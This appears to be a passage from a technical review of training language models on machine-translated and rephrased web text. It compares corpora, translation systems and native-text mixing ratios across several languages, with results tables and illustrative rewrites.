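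The difference in cost is large. From the figures that Idahl and colleagues give, translating the whole English sample into one language took roughly 1,200 to 2,600 kilowatt-hours with a small model. The Tower+ runs took 1.38 million kilowatt-hours for 21 language versions, or about 66,000 each, which is 25 to 55 times as much. The true ratio may be lower. At the speeds the researchers report, Tower+ should have needed about 850,000 GPU-hours, yet the runs used 3.1 million. If the rest was avoidable overhead, the ratio falls to between 7 and 15. (It is also possible that the reported speeds are for servers with four GPUs, in which case the totals roughly agree.)

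A sentence-level model translates each sentence without the context of the others. For example, in "The bakery closed last March. It had been there since 1971," the German translation of "it" should be *sie*, because the word for bakery, *Bäckerei*, is feminine. A model that receives only the second sentence will probably write *es*. It may also address the reader formally in one sentence and informally in the next, or translate a technical term in two different ways on the same page.

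A large language model can use a whole passage to choose the right pronoun, but long passages cause other problems. When Wang and colleagues translated documents with Mistral-7B, a general-purpose language model, they split them into short chunks because earlier research had found that a model rephrasing more than 300 tokens at once can lose information. They also deleted any sentence that Mistral left unfinished. Some Tower+ translations probably also stopped before the document ended, perhaps because of length limits. From the same English documents, the smaller Tower+ model produced 103.3 billion tokens of Swedish and OPUS-MT produced 118.6 billion, though some of that difference could be due to wordiness.

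The small models translated better than their size suggests. Before choosing their systems, Idahl and colleagues had one native speaker of each of seven languages rate six systems' translations of ten documents, without knowing which system had produced each translation. The larger Tower+ model came first in every language. On average, OPUS-MT scored close to four general-purpose language models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters. Ten documents and one rater per language are too few for a firm ranking, but the order agrees with public translation leaderboards.

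### TransWebLLM

Wang and colleagues trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 1.5 trillion tokens of their corpus and compared it with models of similar size on three to five multiple-choice tests in each of the nine target languages. The table also includes a version trained further with some native web text.

| Language | TransWebLLM | With native web text added | Gemma (2.6B) | Qwen3 (1.7B) |
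|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 38.52 | 39.96 | 31.99 | 32.32 |
| Swahili | 43.76 | 44.28 | 40.23 | 38.56 |
| Indonesian | 47.48 | 50.17 | 48.71 | 50.28 |
| Arabic | 39.41 | 39.96 | 37.19 | 38.83 |
| Italian | 45.51 | 46.83 | 44.22 | 48.32 |
| Russian | 46.08 | 46.35 | 48.35 | 49.77 |
| German | 41.59 | 42.10 | 43.50 | 46.25 |
| French | 46.57 | 48.25 | 49.61 | 53.09 |
| Spanish | 45.84 | 46.93 | 49.13 | 51.84 |

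These numbers come from the conference version of November 2025. The February preprint, which people still quote, gives TransWebLLM 44.44 for Swahili and Gemma 40.18. The scores changed only slightly between versions, and the more important difference is that the conference version adds Qwen3. In the preprint, TransWebLLM was level with Gemma, the best multilingual model, on average across the nine languages (43.83 to 43.84). In the conference version it is behind Qwen3, 43.86 to 45.47. That is still respectable, since Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 24 times as many as TransWebLLM.

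As one might expect, translated text helps most in languages where the other models were trained on little native text. TransWebLLM is well behind the best models in French and Spanish, where native text is plentiful. Its Welsh result is more impressive than it looks, because random guessing would score about 31% on those tests. Gemma and Qwen3 score barely above that, so they understand almost no Welsh. TransWebLLM also beats BritLLM, a 3-billion-parameter model built for British languages, by about a point in Welsh.

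TransWebLLM's Swahili average does not reflect its weak result on school science questions with four options. It got 26.8% of these right in Swahili, hardly better than guessing, against 37.1% in English. This is disappointing because the model was trained on the same educational pages in both languages. After further training that included question-and-answer text and computer code, the Swahili score rose to 34.2%, so the model may already have had some of the knowledge without being able to use it in a Swahili test. But its score on a Swahili test of truthfulness fell by ten points during the same training, and its Swahili average hardly changed.

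To test how much the translator matters, Wang and colleagues translated 64 billion tokens of English into French, German and Spanish twice, once with Mistral-7B and once with NLLB. They trained a model on each version, together with the English originals, for 470 billion tokens. CuatroLLM, the model trained on Mistral's translations, averaged 46.47 over the four languages, and the model trained on NLLB's averaged 46.57. Translating whole passages was apparently no better than translating separate sentences. However, Mistral-7B is not an especially good translator. It scored only slightly higher than a dedicated system from 2017 on a standard test of English–French translation. Another important caveat is that both models were tested only on multiple-choice questions.

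The experiment with native text is more informative. Wang and colleagues continued training TransWebLLM for 90 billion tokens, about 40 billion of which were ordinary web pages in the ten languages. The non-English average rose by 1.1 points, but the gain was much larger on tests of the language itself. On French grammar and vocabulary, the model's average rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 79% for CroissantLLM, a French–English model that TransWebLLM beats on the general French tests. The percentages are consistent with two tests of 119 questions each, so the ten points are about 23 extra correct answers. The improvement is clear, but its size is uncertain. There was no control run with 90 billion more tokens of translations only, but it seems unlikely that 6% more of the same training would have produced this gain.

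Indonesian gives the best comparison between translated and native tests. In both XCOPA and COPAL-ID, the model must choose the more plausible of two causes or effects. XCOPA is adapted from an English test, while native speakers wrote COPAL-ID from scratch around Indonesian life. TransWebLLM scored 60.9% on XCOPA but 49.6% on the standard-Indonesian part of COPAL-ID, where guessing gives 50%. With native web text added, the scores rose to 67.1% and 59.8%. COPAL-ID is harder for every model, but the drop is 11 points for TransWebLLM, about 9 for Qwen3 and Gemma3, and only 4 to 5 for the Sailor models, which specialise in South-East Asian languages. Judged on XCOPA alone, TransWebLLM would seem to have a fair grasp of everyday reasoning in Indonesian. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (Velasco and Roque, 2025) also found that models pretrained on translated text were weak on cultural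 nuance, and that training on some native text afterwards helped.

### MultiSynt/MT

MultiSynt/MT, released in July 2026, is larger than TransWebEdu and covers more small languages. It contains 4.8 trillion tokens, or 7.1 trillion counting every translation system's version of the same page. It has 178 billion tokens in Maltese, 182 times as many as HPLT 3.0, and 167 billion in Irish, 153 times as many. MultiSynt/MT and HPLT 3.0 have about the same amount of Swedish, but HPLT 3.0 has five to six times as much German and Spanish.

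Idahl and colleagues trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either translated text or native text from HPLT 2.0, using the same architecture, tokenizer and settings. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on OPUS-MT translations reached the native models' final benchmark score after only about 28 billion tokens. At 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15% higher in relative terms.

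The 72% may be too low. Training programs usually make smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of a run, and benchmark scores tend to rise when they do. This phase took up the last fifth of these runs, so the native models' final scores include its benefit, while the translated models' scores at 28 billion tokens don't. However, the researchers trained each model only once, so the normal variation between runs is unknown, though it would have to be very large to explain a 15% lead.

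A more serious limitation is the choice of languages. All five have more than 60 billion native tokens in HPLT 3.0, so they are not the ones that most need translations. The gain could be larger in languages with little native text, such as Maltese or Irish, or smaller, because translation systems are often worse in such languages. TransWebLLM's results in Welsh and Swahili give some reason for optimism.

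### Fluency and local knowledge

Swedish models trained on translations from OPUS-MT and the two versions of Tower+ tied on the benchmarks, and CuatroLLM likewise tied with its NLLB counterpart. These ties alone don't justify always using the cheapest translator, because DeepSeek V3.1, the language model that judged fluency, rated the writing of models trained on Tower+ translations above that of models trained on OPUS-MT translations. To check the judge, Idahl and colleagues had it rate continuations from five Qwen 2.5 models of increasing size, and its ratings rose steadily with size.

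So the quality of the translator's prose does affect how well a model writes, even though multiple-choice tests don't show it. OPUS-MT is probably good enough for a model that will mostly classify documents, but the extra cost of Tower+ is easier to justify for one that will write for people.

It is still unclear whether training on translated text makes a model less fluent than training on native text. DeepSeek's ratings showed no deficit, but human raters favoured the models trained on native text in five of six languages, all except Bokmål, the more common of Norway's two written standards. However, Spanish had only 20 judgments, and if each language were equally likely to go either way, native text would win in at least five of the six 11% of the time. The human results also pool all the translation systems, so weaker OPUS-MT models could be lowering the results for translated text. Kunz's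 experiments, which used translations from 24 languages, address this question more directly.

Norway also provides the clearest evidence of what translations leave out. Idahl and colleagues trained four models on Norwegian, two on native text (HPLT 2.0 and 3.0) and two on translations (Tower+ and OPUS-MT). At 11 points during training, they tested the models on completing Norwegian idioms and on quizzes from NRK, the public broadcaster. Both native models led on both tests throughout training, and the same happened in Nynorsk, the other written standard. This makes sense, since an English page about banking regulations contains no Norwegian idioms for even a good translator to preserve. The native models were also ahead on average over all 33 Norwegian test configurations.

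The order reversed on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests, one of common sense and one of elementary science, with the models trained on translated text ahead later in training. Differences in training can't explain the reversal, because these were the same four models tested in the same language, but the questions came from a different source.

### Tests translated from English

Many of the tests that researchers use to compare languages started out in English, including Belebele, a reading test, and MMMLU, a translation of the general-knowledge exam MMLU. Wang and colleagues and Idahl and colleagues both used versions of ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday situations) that are machine translations in most languages. A model trained on translated English has an advantage on such tests because its training text covers more of the topics English speakers write about. It may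 also benefit if the questions contain the same slightly unnatural phrasing as that text.

Idahl and colleagues compared how well the two corpora covered the tests' subject matter. They turned test questions and training documents into lists of numbers that reflect their content, as LASER does with sentences, then found the 20 documents from the combined corpora most similar to each question. If both corpora covered the subject equally well, half of these should have been translations. The share was 82% for ARC's harder questions and 53% for HellaSwag. This shows that the translated corpus is closer to the tests, by an amount that varies with the test, but it doesn't prove that the extra coverage caused the higher scores.

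The format of the training text can have a similar effect. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) compared four sources of multilingual text by continuing to pretrain a model with each source as half of the data. Question-and-answer pairs translated from English gave the highest average score over eight languages, well above native web pages, so NVIDIA gave them much more weight in the final mix. But the scores came from Global-MMLU, another multilingual version of MMLU, and question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from Wikipedia articles in several languages also clearly beat the web pages. Much of the gain therefore probably came from practice at answering questions.

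The English pages may also have contained the test questions. Idahl and colleagues searched them for sequences of 8 to 13 words or word pieces from about 30 benchmarks, ignoring common sequences, and flagged 34,969 documents. This is about 0.02% of the sample (the paper has 0.0002%, which seems to be the fraction 0.0002 with a percent sign added). They trained one small English model on the sample with the flagged documents and another on the sample without them, and saw no consistent difference in scores.

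This makes exact copies an unlikely explanation for a 15% gain, but the training experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Two-thirds of the flagged documents matched BoolQ, which wasn't one of the five tests used to compare the two models. Only three matched PIQA or OpenBookQA, which were among the five, so removing those three could hardly have changed the scores on either test. The search would also miss reworded questions.

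### The English pages were better to begin with

The comparison between MultiSynt/MT and HPLT 2.0 has a larger problem, which Idahl and colleagues acknowledge. The translated pages come from the best-rated part of an English corpus, while HPLT 2.0 is a much more ordinary selection of web text. The models trained on translations may have done better simply because their source pages were better. In that case, translation helped only by making good pages available in Danish, and it may even have done some harm that the better selection outweighed.

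Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models*, provide the best evidence that the quality of English pages carries over into their translations. They translated an ordinary English web crawl, mC4, into French and took the French version of FineWeb-Edu's educational pages from TransWebEdu, so that they could vary quality and language separately. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on English, French or both. Using FineWeb-Edu in both languages, rather than only the language tested, lowered performance by less than 1%. Using mC4 in either language lowered it much more.

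All the French in that experiment was translated, so the experiment can't show how translations compare with equally good native text. A Chinese experiment by Seto and colleagues comes closer. It used Chinese FineWeb-Edu, a native corpus whose makers selected pages in the same way as for the English FineWeb-Edu, and tested models on CMMLU, an exam written in Chinese. A model trained half on the native Chinese pages and half on their English translations outperformed one trained only on English FineWeb-Edu translated into Chinese. The advantage of translated English therefore disappeared when both corpora were filtered similarly. Part of the reason must be that the exam covers Chinese subjects, which biases this result in the opposite direction from usual.

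Together with the Norwegian reversal, this suggests that most of the 15% comes from better pages and from tests that suit those pages. There is no good evidence that translating a page improves it.

This may not matter much to a developer, because there often isn't enough good native text. *DAiSy* (2026) applied a strict educational filter to text in six large languages, including French, German and Chinese, and only 39 billion of 2.27 trillion tokens passed, or 1.7%. If the same share of HPLT 3.0's Danish text passed, about 1 billion tokens would be left, compared with 122 billion in MultiSynt/MT. In Maltese, about 17 million tokens would be left, equivalent to a few hundred books. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection*, kept the best 10% of native web pages in German, French and Chinese but 65% in Danish, presumably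 because a stricter filter would have left too little. In small languages, the options are good translated pages and native pages of mixed quality, and a sensible developer would use both. In German or Spanish, stricter filtering of native text could well achieve most of the same gain without translation.

### Translating into English

FineTranslations instead contains text translated from other languages into English. According to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual Parallel Text Dataset* (2026), Hugging Face took web pages in more than 500 languages from FineWeb2, the multilingual companion to FineWeb, and translated them with Gemma3 27B. It limited each language to 50 billion tokens and left out languages whose pages were mostly Bible text or Wikipedia. It translated the pages in chunks of up to 512 tokens, using a sliding window to keep some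 context from one chunk to the next. The resulting dataset has more than a trillion tokens and pairs each English translation with its original.

The main purpose is to train better translation systems from English into small languages. In each pair of texts, the system learns to produce the native original, so it should pick up less translationese than it would from machine output. Hugging Face also trained models on the English translations alone, and they performed about as well as models trained on FineWeb.

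This is useful evidence because English has plenty of text, and any bias in the tests should favour native English pages. Parity suggests that translation by a good model does little damage, at least to benchmark scores. Page selection could still have masked some damage, because Hugging Face used a quality classifier to choose pages in the languages that had one, and FineWeb has no comparable selection. The dataset's makers also ran the comparison themselves.

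### An experiment that would separate the causes

To measure the effects of filtering, translation and subject matter separately, someone would have to change one of them at a time. German would be a good language for this, because it has enough native text to filter strictly and good translation systems in both directions. A researcher could train the same model on four German corpora of equal size:

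- ordinary native pages
- native pages that pass a strict quality filter
- those same filtered pages, translated into English and back into German
- English pages that pass the same filter, translated into German

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Filtered native pages against ordinary native pages | the effect of filtering |
| Filtered native pages against the same pages translated there and back | the damage from translation |
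| Pages translated there and back against translated English pages | the effect of English rather than German subject matter |

The estimate of damage would be somewhat too high because the pages are translated twice. The comparison of subject matter would also slightly favour the English pages, which are translated only once. A researcher could correct for this by translating the English pages into a third language, such as French, and then into German.

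The filter has to be equally strict in both languages, which is hard to achieve. The classifier from Seto and colleagues is a reasonable starting point. It learns only from English examples but works on numerical representations of meaning that many languages share. One could check it by scoring the same pages in English and German and seeing whether the scores agree.

FineWeb2 has about 404 billion tokens of German, so keeping the best tenth would leave about 40 billion. That should be enough, since Idahl and colleagues' translated models overtook the native ones after 28 billion tokens. Translating that much text into another language and back with OPUS-MT would take perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 kilowatt-hours, much less than the Tower+ runs used. The researcher would then need to test all four models on exams from both countries and have a few hundred Germans compare the models' writing.

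## How models trained on translations handle native text

Readers can often tell that a text is a translation even when every sentence in it is correct. Gellerstam introduced the word *translationese* for the habits that give such texts away, in a 1986 study of Swedish novels translated from English. An invented example shows the main ones. A villager might write:

> Hale packed it in last March. Nobody took the shop on. It sells phones now.

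A clumsy translation of the same news from German might read:

> Last March Hale hung the baker's trade on the nail. Because nobody took over the shop, the shop is today a shop for phones.

The translation copies word for word the German idiom of hanging a job on the nail, which means giving it up. "Is today a shop" keeps the German word order. The translation also adds "because" to connect the last two sentences, a link the villager leaves readers to infer. It uses "shop" three times, a small example of the narrower vocabulary that linguists find in translated text.

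The traces that a good modern translation system leaves are mostly differences in frequency, which a classifier can detect. The classifier counts pronouns, word classes and small grammatical words such as "the" and "of" in each passage, and learns from labelled examples which counts are typical of translations. According to Kunz, who reviews this research, simple classifiers reliably separate translated from native text, can identify the source language, and do better at the task than professional translators. The translators probably do worse because readers rarely notice small differences in frequency, such as a few extra pronouns on a page.

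Even if a classifier can distinguish translated text from native text, the differences may not harm a model trained on translations. Checking this requires training models on translations and testing them on native text.

### English learned from 24 languages

Kunz did this with English as the target language, using the web pages that Hugging Face translated for FineTranslations. Each model had 125 million parameters and trained on either 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of English translated from a single language. Native models of the same size trained on FineWeb. Five of the 24 languages, including Faroese and Zulu, had less than a gigabyte of translated text, so the 1-gigabyte comparison covers the other 19.

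The translations had a less varied vocabulary than the native text. The 100-megabyte native sample contained about 836,000 distinct words, while the translated samples had between 351,000 (from Kinyarwanda) and 611,000 (from Javanese). Some of the extra words in the native sample are probably typos and usernames, so the real loss of vocabulary may be smaller than the difference in counts.

The table shows results for the native model and four of the models trained on translations, all at 1 gigabyte. The first four columns are perplexities on native English, where lower is better. The last is the percentage of correct choices on BLiMP, which pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones.

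| Training text | Wikibooks | Wikivoyage | Wikinews | FineWeb | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native English | 12.69 | 15.62 | 11.75 | 15.25 | 75.44 |
| Translated from Swedish | 14.40 | 17.10 | 14.21 | 20.96 | 74.37 |
| Translated from Maltese | 14.37 | 16.87 | 13.44 | 21.34 | 71.84 |
| Translated from Tamil | 15.90 | 21.43 | 14.09 | 25.19 | 73.49 |
| Translated from Javanese | 15.53 | 19.08 | 15.40 | 24.68 | 68.95 |

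No model trained on translated text matched the model trained on native English on any of the four kinds of text. On FineWeb, the model trained on translations from Swedish came closest, but its perplexity was still 37% higher. That figure overstates the effect of translation, because the native model was tested on the same kind of web text it had learned from. On the three Wikimedia sources, the same Swedish-derived model's perplexity was 9% to 21% higher than the native model's. Some of the larger gap on FineWeb could still come from translation, because ordinary web pages contain slang and half-finished sentences that a translation model tends to smooth away, while Wikimedia prose is edited and fairly formal.

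Grammar scores were much closer, with the Swedish-derived model about a point behind. (The native model's score is 75.44 in the paper's table but 76.01 in its text, and the higher figure would make the gap 1.6 points.) At 100 megabytes there was no consistent gap, and the models trained on translations from Swedish and Tamil scored slightly higher than the native one. With ten times as much text, the native model gained 8.3 points and the Swedish-derived one 6.7. Perhaps a small sample of English, native or translated, is enough to learn that "the dogs" takes "bark", while the later gains depend on rarer constructions that translations contain less often.

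Kunz also checked which properties of the source languages went with better models. The best predictor of perplexity was how well Gemma, the model that produced the translations, translates from the language. Higher translation scores went with lower average perplexity on the Wikimedia texts, with a correlation of −0.84 at 100 megabytes and −0.86 at 1 gigabyte. More varied vocabulary also went with lower perplexity at 100 megabytes (−0.56), but not at 1 gigabyte (+0.06).

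Translation quality did not predict grammar scores. The only significant predictor was how similar the source language's sentence structure is to that of English, and only at 1 gigabyte, with a correlation of 0.61. Kunz plausibly concludes that developers who care about grammar should translate from a structurally similar language, but the evidence is weak. The correlation is based on 17 languages, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. The rank correlation is only 0.32, so a few languages may account for most of the effect. Tamil, whose word order is very different from that of English, produced the second-best grammar score. Developers who have a choice would do better to pick a language that the available system translates well.

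Models were also somewhat better at predicting translations from languages similar to the one their training data was translated from, as if each source language produced its own dialect of English. The correlation is weak, about −0.25, and grammar may not be the only cause. Most models did poorly on the text translated from Telugu, apparently because it contains so many people's names. A 10-megabyte sample had 45,654, against 24,694 in native English. Models trained on translations from Kannada and Tamil did better on it, and their training data may have contained more of the same names.

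Translation systems work well into English, so these results probably understate the problem for smaller languages. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) pairs awkwardly translated Swedish sentences with idiomatic alternatives and tests which version existing models assign a higher probability. The models often favoured the translationese. Leaving out the English original made this less frequent, but it was still common. One possible reason is that the models were trained on translated text. Another is that idiomatic phrases tend to use rarer words, which a small model would rate as less likely whatever text it was trained on.

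### Adding native text afterwards

In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque tested whether native text could correct any slightly foreign habits a model picks up from translations. They trained models of 124, 355 and 774 million parameters in Indonesian and Tamil. Some models learned only from native text (4.3 billion tokens in Indonesian and 5 billion in Tamil), and others learned from text translated from English (2.9 billion tokens in Indonesian and 4.8 billion in Tamil). The researchers then continued pretraining the second group on native text (1 billion tokens in Indonesian and 2.5 billion in Tamil).

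Before training on any native text, the larger models trained on translations generally predicted native text better than the smaller ones. The larger models could have used their extra capacity to memorise the translator's quirks, and their predictions of native text would then have stopped improving with size or got worse.

Velasco and Roque also had a language model simplify the English before translation, on the theory that shorter sentences would produce fewer errors. The simplification removed about a quarter of the distinct words from the English, and models trained on the resulting translations predicted native text worse at every size. So the loss of variety outweighed any benefit from easier sentences.

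Models trained first on translations and then on native text (continued pretraining) predicted native text better than models trained only on the same amount of native text. In Tamil, they even outperformed native-only models that had twice as much native text, although they had also seen more text in total (7.3 billion tokens against 5 billion).

The results on a test of syntax are less tidy. It uses pairs of sentences like BLiMP's, so guessing gives 50%.

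| Training text | Indonesian 124M | Indonesian 355M | Indonesian 774M | Tamil 124M | Tamil 355M | Tamil 774M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 53.6 | 52.4 | 57.4 | 71.5 | 62.8 | 70.9 |
| Translated | 47.6 | 50.5 | 49.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 62.8 |
| Translated, then native | 52.9 | 53.7 | 54.5 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Simplified and translated | 46.6 | 49.5 | 49.7 | 61.3 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| Simplified and translated, then native | 52.4 | 52.1 | 56.3 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 70.9 |

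Native text raised the scores of all twelve models trained on translations by 3 to 11 points, and such a consistent gain is unlikely to be luck. Smaller comparisons in the table mean little, because the native Tamil score drops by almost 9 points from the smallest model to the middle one and then climbs back. The Indonesian models trained only on translations scored at or below chance, so the test detected almost no learning.

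Tamil shows the stronger benefit even though its translator was much worse. On BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human one, the Indonesian system scored 38.7 and the Tamil system 4.6. BLEU scores tend to be lower for Tamil because a word carries several endings and one wrong ending prevents a match, but 4.6 is still very low. The Tamil models got more native text afterwards, which may explain much of their recovery. The native Tamil corpus may also have been poor, which would make it easier to beat. It would be risky to conclude that translation quality doesn't matter, especially since it was the best predictor of perplexity in Kunz's experiments.

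The researchers also fine-tuned the models, training them briefly on labelled examples of a task. In Tamil sentiment analysis, the largest model trained on native text scored 86.2%, the one trained on translated text scored 90.6%, and the one trained on translated text with native text added scored 92.1%. But the labelled examples were machine-translated from English, which gave an advantage to models already trained on a lot of the same translator's output.

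Pretraining on translations worked less well than native pretraining for Indonesian toxicity detection, despite that advantage. Native pretraining raised accuracy by 11 to 14 points over a model with no pretraining, while pretraining on translations raised it by 1 to 4. Further training on a billion native tokens closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Insults rely on slang and local grudges, and English web pages contain few Indonesian examples to translate.

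*Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data* (Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya, 2024), an earlier study of Hindi, Gujarati and English, found that a small amount of native text can make up much of the quality lost by training on translations. The researchers first trained a tiny model on native text, then discarded translated documents to which it gave a high perplexity. On Hindi comprehension tasks, an 85-million-parameter model averaged 77.6 when trained on native text, 74.3 on unfiltered translations and 76.6 on filtered ones. Further training on native text, a tenth as much as the model had already seen, raised the average to 77.5. Some of that last gain may come from longer training, because there was no control run with a tenth more translated text.

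The ability to judge grammar was harder to restore with extra native text. Doshi and colleagues trained English models on text translated from Hindi and tested them on CoLA, which measures how well a model judges whether sentences are acceptable English. A score of zero is no better than chance. The model trained on filtered translations scored 34.0, against 40.3 for the one trained on native text. The extra native text raised the score only to 35.8, closing about a quarter of the gap, whereas it closed more than half of the gap in the average over all nine English tests.

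The source language also seemed to matter. Smaller models averaged 68.6 when trained on text translated from Hindi and 60.5 when trained on text translated from Gujarati. Well over half of that difference comes from one test of sentence similarity, on which the Gujarati version scored very poorly, so the general disadvantage is closer to 3 points than 8.

These models are tiny by current standards. The published version of the study, *Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese* (2024), also continued the pretraining of Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, and found translated text competitive with native text there too. But both models had already been trained on a large amount of native text, so this result is only weak evidence of how a model that starts out on translations would perform.

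### Why test scores and native prose come apart

Translating a page about photosynthesis preserves nearly all of its facts but changes the phrasing, which affects the loss on nearly every token.

On a multiple-choice test, much of that effect cancels out. The model prefers answer A to answer B if ln p(A) − ln p(B) is above zero. Suppose that unfamiliar native phrasing lowers both log-probabilities by the same amount d. Then

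(ln p(A) − d) − (ln p(B) − d) = ln p(A) − ln p(B)

and the choice stays the same, although the loss has gone up. The 37% gap in perplexity between Kunz's native and Swedish-derived models on FineWeb is a difference in loss of about 0.32 per token. If it fell equally on every answer, it wouldn't change a single score. Fine-tuned tests hide the problem in another way, since the model only has to produce a label and never has to write or predict a native sentence.

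The penalty doesn't cancel out when phrasing distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones. That is probably why models trained on native text did best on the Norwegian idioms that Idahl and colleagues tested, and it would also explain the lasting gap on CoLA.

A collection of texts that exists in both Basque and Spanish makes it possible to separate the effect of phrasing from that of subject matter. In *Not Enough Data to Pre-train Your Language Model?*, Urbizu, San Vicente and colleagues (2023) trained one BERT model on the Basque side and another on a machine translation of the Spanish side into Basque. BERT is an older type of model that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The translation had 16% fewer distinct words than the native text. The model trained on it averaged 68.7 on nine Basque tasks, against 69.2 for the native one, and correctly guessed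 42.0% of hidden words in native news, against 43.8%.

Translation alone lowered accuracy in predicting native text by less than 2 points. The drop was much larger when the content differed too. A model trained on 2.17 billion words translated from a general Spanish corpus correctly predicted 49.7% of the hidden words, against 61.1% for a model trained on 351 million native words. Replacing the general corpus with translated news from outlets in the Basque Country raised the result to 53.7%, although the news corpus was less than a fifth the size.

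Most of the deficit therefore seems to come from the pages' topics and the people and things they name, with a smaller part due to translationese. The exact split is uncertain. The paired corpus had only about 29 million words on each side, and in Kunz's experiments the grammar gap appeared only with more text. Such collections also often contain human translations on the supposedly native side, which would make the gap look smaller. And each Basque model had its own tokenizer, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

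### How much native text, and when

Urbizu and colleagues also varied the share of native text in the mix. They combined the 351 million native words with the general translated corpus, repeating the native text as often as needed to reach each share.

| Native share of training text | Average over nine tasks | Hidden words guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71.40 | 49.67 |
| 20% | 72.38 | 58.64 |
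| 50% | 73.12 | 59.84 |
| 80% | 73.47 | 61.05 |
| 100% | 73.40 | 61.07 |
| Translated text first, native text for the last quarter | 72.75 | 58.61 |

Making native text a fifth of the corpus closes nearly four-fifths of the gap in predicting native news, and adding more helps little. The researchers recommend the mix with 80% native text because it has the highest task average. However, it beats purely native text by only 0.07 points, while scores on individual tasks typically varied by more than a point between runs. It seems fairer to conclude that the translations neither helped nor hurt once native text made up most of the corpus.

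They also concluded that mixing works better than training in sequence. But the sequential model spent only a quarter of its training on native text, so it should be compared with the 20% mix, and the two score almost the same on both measures. The amount of native training seems to have mattered more than when it happened.

The purely native model is a stronger baseline than it appears. All the models trained for a million steps, or roughly 131 billion tokens, so it must have gone through its 351 million words more than 200 times. BERT hides different words on each pass, so it can probably keep learning from repeated text for longer than a model that predicts the next token. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models with Synthetic Data*, Kiyomaru, Oda and colleagues (2026) compared ways to make up for a shortage of Japanese web text. Adding synthetic Japanese text worked better than repeating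 the native text or adding English, and nearly as well as adding more native text. If translations generally have the same effect as that synthetic text, they help a current model more than the Basque results suggest.

The Basque experiment is still the most direct test of the ratio of native to translated text. In *KletterMix*, Kraus, Härle and colleagues (2026) translated an English training mixture into 725 billion tokens of German. Small models trained on it did better on German tests than models trained on established German corpora. Their larger experiment, at 7 billion parameters, varied the mix of languages to see how much German a model could gain without losing its English, so it doesn't show how much of the German should be native.

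For a language with little text, the evidence favours translating a large and varied set of English pages without simplifying them, filtering the output with a small model trained on native text, and using all the decent native text available. Pages about the region are worth translating first, from whichever language has them. Native text should make up at least a fifth of training, and more if the model will write for people. Saving some native text for the end of training is reasonable, since continued pretraining on it worked in Indonesian and Tamil and did little damage to what the models had learned from translations. Their scores on Indonesian inference questions, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, fell by about a point at most. No one has shown that this order works better than mixing in the same text from the start.

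Even a one-fifth share of native text is hard to reach in some languages. MultiSynt/MT has about 180 times as much Maltese text as HPLT 3.0, so a developer who used all the translations would have to repeat the native text about 45 times to reach that share. If the developer used only the best ninth of the translations, five passes over the native text would be enough.

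## Rephrasing web pages and generating new text

Only a minority of the many English web pages are high quality. Developers who want more good English text can have a model rewrite existing pages or write new ones from scratch. Rewriting has become more common, and it produced most of Trinity Large's synthetic text.

### How a page becomes a rewrite

*Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called WRAP, and the basic steps have changed little since. A program cuts each page into passages, which WRAP limits to 300 tokens. A language model (Mistral-7B in WRAP) then receives each passage with a prompt, such as one asking for a paraphrase in "high-quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia".

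The developer then checks the rewrites. *RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) scored every rewrite with the quality classifier it also used on ordinary pages, and kept roughly the best tenth. Such a classifier doesn't measure whether a rewrite agrees with its source. Finally, the developer mixes the rewrites with original pages. WRAP used equal amounts of each so that the trained model would still learn to handle typos and slang.

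Take this invented post from a gardening blog:

> Home > Blog > Garden (14 comments) ok so SLUGS!! put copper tape round the raised bed in april and they went straight over it lol. beer trap got 30 odd the first night tho. leave the rim an inch above the soil or the beetles fall in and drown, found that out the hard way. SHARE THIS POST

An encyclopedic rewrite might read:

Slugs can cross copper tape placed around a raised bed. Beer traps are more effective and can catch about 30 slugs in a night. The rim should stand 2.5 centimetres above the soil to keep beetles from falling in.

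A question-and-answer rewrite:

> Why should the rim of a beer trap stand above the soil? A raised rim keeps beetles from falling in and drowning. Is copper tape a reliable barrier against slugs? No, it isn't.

And a tutorial:

> How to trap slugs with beer. 1. Sink a clean jar into the soil, leaving 2.5 centimetres of the rim showing. 2. Half fill it with beer. 3. Empty and refill it each morning.

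| Rewrite | Gained | Lost | Added by the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | Clean sentences, no menu text | The month, the drowned beetles, the gardener's voice | A general claim that beer works better, based on one night |
| Questions and answers | A reason attached to the question it answers | The number of slugs | A general verdict on copper tape, based on one failure |
| Tutorial | Steps in the right order | The copper tape | A clean jar, half full, emptied daily |

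The tutorial's additions about slug traps are sensible, but they come from the generator's earlier training. Even rephrasing can therefore add information that wasn't in the original page.

Real output is often messier. Niklaus and colleagues published four rewrites of an article about the architect Paul Revere Williams. In the tutorial, he becomes the first black fellow of the American Institute of Architects (AIA) in 1957. In the FAQ, he joins "the AIA's first Black Fellowship", which makes an honour given to one man sound like an organisation he joined. The intended maths problem contains no calculation and only asks who Williams was.

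### Writing without a source page

When a model generates textbook-style text, the facts come from the model, and most of the variety has to come from the list of seed topics, because the model writes much the same chapter each time it gets the same request.

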